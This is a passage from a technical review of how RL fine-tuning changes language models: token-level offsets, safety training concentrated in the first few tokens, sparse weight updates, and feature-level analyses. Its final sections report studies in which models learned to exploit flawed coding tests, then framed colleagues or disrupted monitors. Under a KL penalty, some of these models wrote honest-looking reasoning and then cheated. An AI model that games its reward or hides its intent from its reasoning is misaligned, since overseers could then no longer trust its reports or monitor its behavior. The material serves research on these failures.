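| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

Across five measures of chat training, the offset closed an average of 88% of the gap between the large base and the large tuned model. This average overstates what the offset adds, because the small tuned model alone would have closed 91% of the gap on following instructions. The offset closed only about half of the gap on mathematics and about a third on code.

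Proxy-tuning had its largest effects on style and planning steps. In solutions to math problems, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right side, where it gives the result. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that tuning affects reasoning and style more than knowledge. But the base model may already have assigned higher probabilities to the results than to the setup, which would leave less room for an increase.

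### Why a small model's offset can be wrong for a large one

If a small and a large model both reached their optimum for the same reward and β, their log ratios for a whole response would differ only by a constant for each prompt, so the small model's offset would be exactly right for the large one. At each token, however, the soft value depends on how well the model can complete the response, so the small model's offset may not be right for the large one.

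For example, suppose a problem has an easy method and a hard one. The small model succeeds 20% of the time with the easy method and 0.1% with the hard one. The large model succeeds 30% of the time with the easy method and 90% with the hard one. At β = 0.1, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the small model's offset multiplies the odds of starting the easy method rather than the hard one by about 190. The large model's own optimum would instead triple the odds in favor of the hard method. This could explain part of the shortfall on mathematics and code, where larger models can carry out plans that smaller ones can't.

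Li and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier proof requires the small model to be at its own optimum, which is hard to verify because the true reward is unknown. In their experiments, pairing a small aligned model with a large unaligned one raised the average gold reward from 3.13 to 4.06 with a 13-billion-parameter model and from 5.63 to 6.14 with an 8-billion-parameter one. However, ordinary speculative sampling should reproduce the large model's own behavior and so score about 3.13 with the 13-billion-parameter model, but it scored 3.85. Noise or implementation details may therefore account for much of that model's gain.

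### Offsets from reasoning models

Later work applied the formula to long chains of reasoning, which depend on more than tone or word choice. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5 models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL, so the offsets include no effects of SFT. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the AIME 2024 competition.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
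| 32B base | 68.6% | 3.3% |
| 32B base plus 1.5B offset | 73.7% | 12.5% |
| 32B base plus 7B offset | 79.0% | 16.4% |
| 32B base plus 14B offset | 80.7% | 18.3% |
| 14B after RL | 78.2% | 14.4% |
| 32B after RL | 81.3% | 27.6% |

With the 14B offset, the base model gained 95% of what RL would have given it on MATH500 and 62% on AIME. The 14B model alone would have closed 76% and 46% of these gaps, so the combination's advantage over the small model was again much smaller than the headline figures, at 19 and 16 percentage points. The offset fell furthest short on the harder problems, which also fits the example of the two methods.

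Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, improved a 32-billion-parameter model using the offset from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Alone, the larger model averaged 35.0% across six benchmarks and the smaller one averaged 33.1%. Adding the offset raised the larger model to 42.5%, which is 45% of the way to a 32B model tuned on 1,000 worked solutions and 30% of the way to one tuned on 800,000. Neither model did nearly as well alone, so the larger model must have supplied some of the ability itself.

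Zhang and colleagues had less success with offsets from RL, which raised scores on two AIME competitions by only 1.7 to 2.9 points. With 30 problems per competition and eight attempts at each problem, that is four to seven more correct answers out of 240, which could easily be chance.

An offset can also work across model families. In the same study, an offset from Qwen models raised the MATH500 accuracy of EXAONE, a Korean model, by 25.9 points. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) improved Llama 3.1 with an offset from OLMo 2 models an eighth of its size. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the method to models that reason about images, and *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) extends it to flow models, which generate outputs by gradually transforming noise.

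### Where RL changes a reasoning response

An offset could be small at every token or large at only a few. To find out which, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) gave a base model and its RL-trained version the same text and compared their next-token predictions in *Sparse but Critical*. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 nats for predictions with no overlap.

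On responses to AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a 32B model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for one trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. Average divergence was highest at the beginning of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly at the end, but individual responses had isolated peaks throughout.

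Training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, still left most of the model's predictions unchanged. The changes were more widespread than with SimpleRL, but the two recipes differ in too many ways to attribute this to the penalty. A more controlled comparison varied only DAPO's clipping limit on a 7B model. The tighter limit led to changes at fewer positions, but the largest changes were larger.

When Ouyang and colleagues fed a base model text from its RL-trained version, the base model's top choice matched the next token more than 95% of the time. This agreement might seem unsurprising, since most tokens follow predictably from the text before them, but training doesn't always change so few predictions. SFT on the same 32B base model changed predictions at many more positions, throughout the response.

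The few changed positions also account for much of the improvement. The Qwen team generated text with the base model but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL model's, and accuracy rose toward the RL model's level as they replaced more. Replacing a similarly small number of the RL model's tokens with the base model's brought accuracy back down to the base level. This is consistent with the critical tokens that Vassoyan and colleagues found in addition problems. DAPO also sometimes changed predictions that the base model had made with high confidence.

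### Safety training and the first few tokens

The changes from safety training can be even more concentrated. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the KL between safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models and their base models at each position of a fixed set of unsafe answers. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment.

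A refusal can depend on very few tokens because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training only has to make the opening words likely. When Qi and colleagues began a base Llama 2 model's responses with the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful responses fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording.

Once a policy nearly always begins with a refusal, on-policy training rarely samples an unsafe beginning, so the policy gets almost no feedback on what to do after one. This lack of feedback, rather than the formula for the optimal policy, keeps the change shallow. Suppose the reference model would correct itself after an unsafe beginning 1% of the time, and that doing so earns an extra reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would correct itself 99.6% of the time. But if the policy being trained begins that way once in a million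 responses, never learning to recover lowers its average reward by less than a millionth.

SFT and DPO can also have this problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, their gradient at the start of training comes mainly from the early tokens.

### Whether deeper safety training lasts longer

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the change by fine-tuning Llama 2's chat model on 256 examples in which a response switches to a refusal partway through. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behavior. The KL from the base model rose at later positions, and the model's win rate on general instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model kept more of its safety training when they fine-tuned it further on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo that training, though often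 less completely.

They also tested whether a strong pull on the early tokens could protect a model whose safety training was already shallow. During later fine-tuning, they held it to the safety-trained model with a coefficient of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. As with β, a larger coefficient means a stronger pull. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the position-dependent pull it reached only 3.2%. The summaries scored almost as well, at 50.1 against 51.7. Gemma's safety hardly declined on the same task with or without the pull. For Llama 2, then, it mattered a great deal which tokens the penalty applied to, and a single value of β can't vary the penalty by position.

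Two recent papers disagree on whether the change should extend through the whole response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train models to reason about safety before answering. The KL from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones, which the paper interprets as evidence of deep alignment. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the intervention concentrated, but moves it from the opening words of a refusal to an explicit decision that follows an assessment of the conversation. The KL between its models with and without safety training peaks near that decision and then fades. These KL profiles show where two models differ, but finding out how much further training would remove the difference requires retraining, as Qi and colleagues did.

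### What a successful offset leaves open

The best evidence that RL draws on existing abilities is that a large base model reasons better with a small model's offset added to its outputs than either model does alone. The offset can lead the large model to check a step, but the large model must supply much of the knowledge needed to do so. An offset from another model family is stronger evidence, because it contains no information about the large model's internal features.

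The correction may still take a lot of computation, as in the earlier prime-number example. In these experiments, two complete language models, each with a billion or more parameters, produced the offset by reading all the text so far. Their success sets only a high upper limit on how much computation the correction needs.

A successful offset also doesn't show whether training the large model directly would reorganize its layers. A failed offset is just as hard to interpret, because the small model may be too weak to identify which plans the large one could finish.

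The evidence for a shallow change would be stronger if a correction that does little computation of its own could reproduce the trained model. The correction could be a fixed bonus for each token in the vocabulary, or a single added layer that takes the reference model's final activations as input. If such a correction reproduced a model trained at β = 0.1 but not one trained at β = 0.001, that would also link the depth of the change to the KL coefficient. The small-model experiments can't establish this link, because they use offsets from finished models and don't vary the β used to train them.

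## What changes in the weights and internal features

Researchers also compare trained models directly with their starting points, because output offsets can't show what RL does inside a network. They can count the weights that changed or look for changes in the models' internal features.

### How many weights RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models with the versions they were trained from, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. RL and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were still unchanged after thousands of steps of RL.

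The changed weights were spread fairly evenly through the network, except that the layer-normalization weights hardly changed. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model, froze every weight that RL had left unchanged, and repeated the training. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards individual reasoning steps, the partly frozen model scored 72.2% on MATH500, against 69.8% for the original run. The two trained models agreed on 90.5% of their weights to within 0.00001, and on all of them to within 0.0001. The match to within 0.0001 is weak evidence because, at the learning rate they used, a weight would have to move in the same direction for about 200 steps to change by that much. Many weights in the starting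 model might therefore match just as closely.

The KL penalty seemed to have little effect on how many weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, and 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They don't give the value of β, which sets the penalty's strength. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, also reports that disabling or strengthening the penalty made little difference. But the paper adds little support because it mostly repeats the earlier findings and gets the names of several algorithms wrong, such as expanding GRPO as "Gated PPO".

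The training data seemed to matter much more than the KL penalty. DPO's loss includes a pull toward the reference model, yet DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged in two models trained on responses unlike their own. It left 81% unchanged in a model that had first been through SFT on similar data. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly because the training data is close to what the policy already produces. Several of these models came from different training recipes, so other settings may have contributed.

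### How rounding hides small updates

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight near 0.02 might have to move in the same direction for about 20 steps before its rounded value changed.

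Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% also kept the same bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same gap in a 30-billion-parameter model, where fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights changed between updates to the copy that generates responses, while more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights did.

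RL pushes on almost every weight, but usually too gently to change its rounded value. The weight changes in the model that runs are therefore sparse, but this doesn't mean that RL selects a small circuit and ignores the rest of the network. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 also distorts the count, because a weight of 0.000001 could double and still be counted as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in a model trained with PPO, but barely moved in one trained with GRPO. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a better measurement, a test matched to the bfloat16 format, and still found more unchanged weights after RL (36% to 92%) than after SFT (0.6% to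 19%).

Part of that gap comes from the learning rate, which Miahi and Belilovsky identify as the main control on sparsity. RL typically needs a lower rate than SFT because large policy updates make training unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 0.000005 destabilized training. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

This helps explain why removing the KL penalty changed so little. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, whether or not the gradient includes a KL term. The penalty can change the direction of a step and how consistently a weight moves, but it has little direct effect on how many weights cross a rounding boundary. Comparing 69.8% with 68.8% is therefore not a sensitive test of whether β limits how deeply training changes the model.

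### Where the updates fall

Besides counting the changed weights, Zhu and colleagues compared their locations in five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. The changed weights formed similar stripes across the weight matrices. In a middle layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

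The stripes also tended to fall outside the most influential parts of each matrix. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and the strongest patterns account for most of the matrix's effect. RL left the strengths almost unchanged and barely rotated the strongest patterns. SFT rotated them much more, even in a comparison of SFT and RL models with similar mathematics scores. RL changed small weights more often than chance would predict, and it changed the entries that contribute most to the strongest patterns less often. Rounding partly explains the result for small weights. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so a small update there is more likely to change the stored value.

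Mukherjee and colleagues also report that RL's updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, which need not conflict with these results. Rank is the number of independent patterns in an update, however weak they are, so a tiny change to a matrix can have full rank. Rounding can raise the rank further by erasing parts of a simple pattern and leaving others. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that adapters limited to a single pattern per matrix can match full RL training, which also suggests that high rank is a poor sign of a deep change.

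To test whether it matters which weights change, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with some weights frozen from the start. When they trained only the weights that were small or outside the strongest patterns, roughly 70% of the total, the policy reached a similar accuracy to a full run, and its KL from the starting model grew in much the same way. When they trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to the strongest patterns, KL grew more slowly and the results were worse.

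A second test is less convincing. The researchers rearranged the attention heads and rotated the coordinates in certain layers without altering what the model computed, and the overlap between runs in those layers fell to chance. They consider this strong evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model determines where updates go. But rearranging the weights changes their positions, so the overlap could fall even if RL made the same functional change.

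Their explanation of the pattern starts from a limit on KL. If one training step changes the weights by Δ, the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the outputs respond to movement in each direction. Suppose a step may use 0.005 nats. In a direction where F is 100, the weights can move by 0.01, while in a direction where F is 1, they can move by 0.1. A limit on KL therefore leaves more room for changes that barely affect the output.

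Zhu and colleagues call this limit the "KL anchor", but it comes from small, clipped updates and doesn't require a KL penalty. They left the penalty out of most of their training runs so that it wouldn't obscure the pattern. The formula also shows that a large β doesn't necessarily keep the weights close to their starting values, because the penalty hardly resists movement in directions that barely affect responses to the training prompts.

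### Tracking features through RL

Individual weights are hard to interpret, so other researchers study a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads and writes text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer represents each token as a list of 1,536 numbers. A single number usually contributes to many properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite such a list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. For example, it might represent one token as 0.8 times a "new reasoning step" direction plus 0.3 times a "plus sign" direction.

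The SAE learns to reconstruct the original activations from a few directions at a time, called features. Because it can use only a few at once, each feature tends to stand for something specific, which researchers identify by reading the text on which the feature is most active. Two SAEs trained separately can number their features differently, so feature 500 in one may be unrelated to feature 500 in the other.

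In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints, from the starting model to step 600. For each layer they studied, they trained one SAE on the pooled activations from all 13 checkpoints. Their main dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

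Only about ten features changed substantially, and they changed gradually. The largest drift in any feature grew with depth, from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the end of the 28-layer network. Later layers accumulate the effects of changes in earlier ones, so some increase with depth is likely even if RL alters every layer equally.

Most of the features that grew stronger track formatting and the layout of a solution, such as paragraph breaks, the edges of LaTeX formulas and the start of a new reasoning step, and another tracks arithmetic operators. The features that weakened track the people, objects and units in a problem, or connecting text. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their experiments on what the features cause were inconclusive at those sizes.

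The SAE leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so RL may have made other changes that this method can't detect. The size of the drift also varies greatly within the paper, where a comparison of training runs lists increases of 0.11 to 0.81 for some of the leading features, far above 0.060. The difference between early and late layers is therefore more informative than any single value.

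### Reproducing the gain by steering

To find out whether the features affected behavior, Du and colleagues added the directions that RL had strengthened to the starting model's activations at layer 27. This technique is called steering. It leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α · (sum of the feature directions)

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. The training reward required a correct answer inside a marked wrapper, so there are two measures of accuracy. Strict accuracy requires both the correct answer and the wrapper, while lenient accuracy requires only the correct answer.

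| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, α = 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered, α = 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, α = 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At the best strength, steering matched RL on all three measures within the margin of error, and steering along random directions did not have the same effect. The paper's abstract reports that steering recovers about 80% of the gain from RL, but these figures put the recovery above 100% for strict accuracy. Both numbers are uncertain because the reported margins correspond to a test of only about 120 problems. The 95% interval for strict accuracy at α = 10 runs from 13.1% to 27.1%.

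Lenient accuracy moved little under either method. In one example, the starting model worked out the correct answer, 7, but left off the wrapper, while the RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and added it. The starting model already solved over a quarter of the problems but used the wrapper only 9% of the time, so it could earn much more reward by adding the wrapper, without getting better at mathematics.

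The KL penalty favors whatever change earns the most reward per nat, so a strong penalty would not necessarily confine learning to formatting. Formatting was that change here, but under another reward it might be something else. Raising the share of wrapped answers from 9.2% to 53.3% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.63 nats. At β = 0.1, this would incur a penalty of 0.063, about half of the 0.125 gain in average reward. At β = 1, the penalty would exceed the gain, so the formatting change would no longer be worthwhile. Du and colleagues don't report the β they used.

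### Reasoning gains that steering did not reproduce

Longer training may have improved the model's reasoning as well as its formatting. Du and colleagues found that progress had stalled because the learning rate was falling on a schedule. After 2,000 more steps from that point at a constant rate, the model reached a lenient accuracy of 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. On 120 problems, this would mean 13 more correct answers, too few to rule out chance. The share of answers in a wrapper rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. In the original run, about 86% of the total increase in feature activation had come in the first 50 steps, mostly from formatting features.

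Removing a small set of arithmetic-linked features from the RL model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The arithmetic features therefore seem necessary for some of the model's calculations.

Adding these features to the starting model as a fixed direction did not reproduce the effect of RL. Holding them at a chosen level worked somewhat better, raising accuracy by 6 points, compared with about 34 points from RL under the same evaluation. Directly raising the logits of the tokens associated with the features made performance worse. During a response, the features stayed active in the RL model but faded in the starting model. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which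 a constant addition to one layer can't supply.

Other evidence suggests that much of the arithmetic ability existed before RL, and none of the findings above show that RL built the arithmetic features from scratch. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematics-focused base model got wrong on its most likely answer but solved after RL. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. In a separate test, worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after RL without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. The gain from examples was therefore nearly as large as the gain from RL on GSM8K, but only about a third as large on MATH-500.

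### Comparing models with a crosscoder

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used another tool, the crosscoder. It works like an SAE but reads the activations of two or more models on the same text. The models share one list of features, and the crosscoder learns a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature matters in only one model, its direction in the other shrinks toward zero. For each feature, they calculated

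score = length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

A feature with a length of 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model scores 0.75. A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it is almost unique to the tuned model.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems. RL rewarded only correct final answers, while SFT trained the models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features that scored above 0.8 and nearly eliminated some of the base model's features, while RL did little of either. A crosscoder covering the base, SFT and RL models together showed the same difference. Shi and colleagues conclude that RL mainly changes how strongly a model uses features it already shares with the base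 model.

They set the KL coefficient to zero, so a KL penalty can't explain the limited change. The learning rate might explain part of it, because it was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. Their score also compares only the lengths of the directions, so a feature that RL had rotated could still count as shared. The crosscoders cover only the middle layer of each model, whereas Du and colleagues found the largest drift near the end.

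Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL and SFT models in a way that depends less on labeled features. They measured whether a model still treated the same passages as similar after training, using random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task.

One result from the crosscoder study suggests more change during RL. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at each of five checkpoints. The SFT lists overlapped heavily, while adjacent RL lists had almost nothing in common until late in training. They interpret this as continual reorganization. But if few features are specific to the RL model, small fluctuations could reshuffle the top 50 without much change in the network.

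### A small set of features behind transfer

Training on mathematics also affected the models' performance outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.1% to 50.5% after RL. Guessing would give 20% on this five-choice test, so RL may have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

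To look for the cause, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right on five non-mathematical tests. They compared the two models' features at the final token and kept those that were much more active in the RL model on all five tests. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

Setting these features to zero made the RL models miss 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the test. Fixing them at a high value made the base models answer 12.5% to 55.6% correctly. The interventions also had clear effects on two tests that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the features control transfer across tasks and that the base models already had the necessary knowledge.

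The choice of questions makes these effects look stronger than they are. The base models had answered every selected question wrongly, so any disturbance that changed their answers could raise their accuracy but not lower it. On LogiQA, one of the two additional tests, strengthening the features brought the base models to 23.3% and 24.0%, about what random guessing would achieve with four choices. On PIQA, the other, each question has only two choices, so any switch from a wrong answer gives the right one.

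The 55.6% score on SciQ, a four-choice science test, is hard to explain by guessing, so some of the features probably do help. A control that changed the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much they help. Du and colleagues ran controls like this, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

### The missing comparison across KL coefficients

An experiment on the penalty's role would train the same model with RL at several values of β and compare internal drift between policies that earn the same reward. No known published study has done this. The closest is *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, which varied β in SFT. It trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and code and measured how much training changed their scores on alignment tests.

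| β in SFT | Average change in alignment scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points |

A stronger penalty clearly reduced change, including improvements. It also seemed to limit shifts in the internal directions for alignment concepts. During SFT without a penalty, these directions kept moving away from where they started even when a behavior such as sycophancy partly recovered, so similar outputs don't guarantee similar internals. But SFT, unlike RL, learns from fixed examples. The comparison also doesn't control for performance on the new task, so the models trained with a larger β may have changed less partly because they learned less.

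The same problem would affect a simple sweep over β in RL. Suppose a run at β = 0.001 solved 60% of the problems and one at β = 0.1 solved 40%. A larger internal change in the first run might come from the weaker penalty, or from what the model had to learn to solve the extra problems. Comparing checkpoints with equal reward would separate these explanations. At a given success rate, the smallest possible KL from the reference is the same for every β, so the comparison would show whether a stronger penalty avoids internal changes that the reward didn't require.

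Almost none of the existing studies vary β, so they can't show how the strength of the KL penalty affects changes in the weights and internal features. Zhu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Shenfeld and colleagues all found restrained changes in RL runs without a penalty, so other aspects of RL, such as small steps and training on the policy's own responses, can be enough to limit the changes. A penalty might still make the changes smaller, or alter which layers and features they affect. Du and colleagues' results can't show whether it does, because their β is unknown and they didn't compare it with another value.

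Fixed-SAE Track could be adapted for the missing experiment by training one SAE on activations from runs at every β, so that each feature would mean the same thing in every run. The comparison would also need several random seeds, because Du and colleagues found that even the most strengthened features varied considerably between RL algorithms. Measuring weight changes in 32-bit precision would keep rounding from hiding small differences between the runs.

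## Whether the penalty changes how far a learned exploit generalizes

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests during RL may cheat only there, or it may also behave badly in situations unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after using SFT to teach models to write code with hidden security flaws. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, recount that these models also suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions and expressed racist and sexist views.

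Also in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from RL. Their models learned to exploit flaws in the company's own coding environments and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They also varied β, so their experiments provide some evidence on whether the KL penalty affects how far an exploit generalizes.

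### Learning to cheat at different values of β

Golechha and colleagues used competitive programming problems that the models could almost never solve honestly. The environment had three flaws that let a wrong program pass its tests. In the main experiments, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. A response earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the required format.

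The experiments used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion. Each was trained at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to cheat at most of these values. In a further sweep up to β = 0.1, Olmo 32B learned to cheat faster when β was lower.

The team then tested whether the models would misbehave in other situations, for example by framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses and flagged only clear signs of malice, deception or power-seeking. The table shows the most misaligned runs from the main experiments.

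| Model | β | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0 | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |

The overall scores equal the sum of four test results divided by six, so two tests that the team dropped apparently still count as zeros. This lowers every score by a third but doesn't affect comparisons between models.

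Misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. Most of the cheating models did worse on the two tests shown than models given the same training in an environment without the flaws. But the comparison models all trained at β = 0.02, so when a cheating model trained at β = 0 does worse than its comparison model, the cause could be either the cheating or the missing penalty.

### Reasoning that stops matching behavior

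The penalty had a clearer effect on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Without a penalty, Olmo 32B learned to cheat and described the cheating in its reasoning. With a penalty of β = 0.02, it wrote what looked like an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated.

In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up by the same three researchers, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They repeated the Olmo 32B comparison with three random seeds and used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each response matched the behavior. The penalty increased the mismatch rate with every seed. In Qwen2.5-32B, which they trained with one seed, the rate was about 70% without a penalty and nearly 100% with it. They suspect Qwen's rate without a penalty was higher because its earlier training had included correct reasoning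 on similar problems.

They attribute this to the reward and the penalty acting on different parts of the response. The reward depends on whether the tests pass, so it pushes the answer toward cheating and affects the reasoning only if the reasoning changes the chance of passing. Once the model can cheat without first writing about it, the reward has little effect on the reasoning, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward what the reference model would have written.

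This could happen even with a very weak penalty. At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2% to 3% of the loss. Suppose the reference model begins with honest-looking reasoning 99% of the time and describes the cheat 1% of the time. Counting only the KL of that choice, the policy would describe the cheat half the time if doing so raised the expected reward by

β · ln 99 = 0.02 × 4.6 ≈ 0.09

With 4 points for passing, this is equivalent to raising the chance of passing by 2.3 percentage points. If describing the cheat raises that chance by less, honest-looking reasoning remains more common. GRPO-style training rescales rewards, which would change the exact figure, but a small β can still have a large effect when both kinds of reasoning earn almost the same reward.

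However, the optimal policy under the KL penalty wouldn't necessarily show this mismatch, because the penalty applies to the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose the reference model describes the cheat in 1% of its responses, and cheats in half of those but in only one in a thousand of the others. It then describes the cheat and carries it out in 0.5% of all responses, and cheats after honest-looking reasoning in about 0.1%. Both kinds of response earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion at every β above zero. About 83% of its cheating responses would describe the cheat in their reasoning.

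The difference may come from how the team applied the penalty, which they added to the loss token by token, as GRPO does. A sentence that describes the cheat makes the cheating answer much more likely under the reference model, but this kind of penalty doesn't reward the sentence for that. Subtracting the penalty from the reward of the whole response would reward it, and so might cause less mismatch. Training the same model both ways would test this.

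UK AISI relates the result to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which predicts when it is safe to reward or penalize a chain of thought. Under this framework, it is unsafe when the text that scores best can't also describe the computation behind a high-scoring answer. UK AISI shows that a KL penalty can create this conflict even if developers never deliberately score the reasoning. It therefore argues that a company that claims not to optimize its models' reasoning should disclose any such penalty.

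It is hard to tell how often this happens outside the experiments. UK AISI lists Kimi among the open models trained with this kind of penalty, but that conflicts with Lambert's account of the recent Kimi recipes. The effect should be weaker for exploits that a model has to work out in writing, because the reward would then reinforce reasoning about them. The three exploits in these experiments were simple and worked on every problem.

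### Testing the explanation

When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the answer, the mismatch between reasoning and behavior fell by about half. With no penalty, Olmo 32B's reasoning matched its behavior. The penalty's direct effect on the reasoning therefore seems to matter, but it isn't the whole cause of the mismatch. One possible reason is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so penalizing the answer can also affect the reasoning.

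In another test, the team kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the reasoning and the behavior didn't match. This nearly eliminated the mismatch, although the model could still earn 4 points by cheating. The KL divergence measurements fit the same explanation, since the reasoning had moved much less from the reference model in the run with mismatched reasoning than in the run that rewarded a match.

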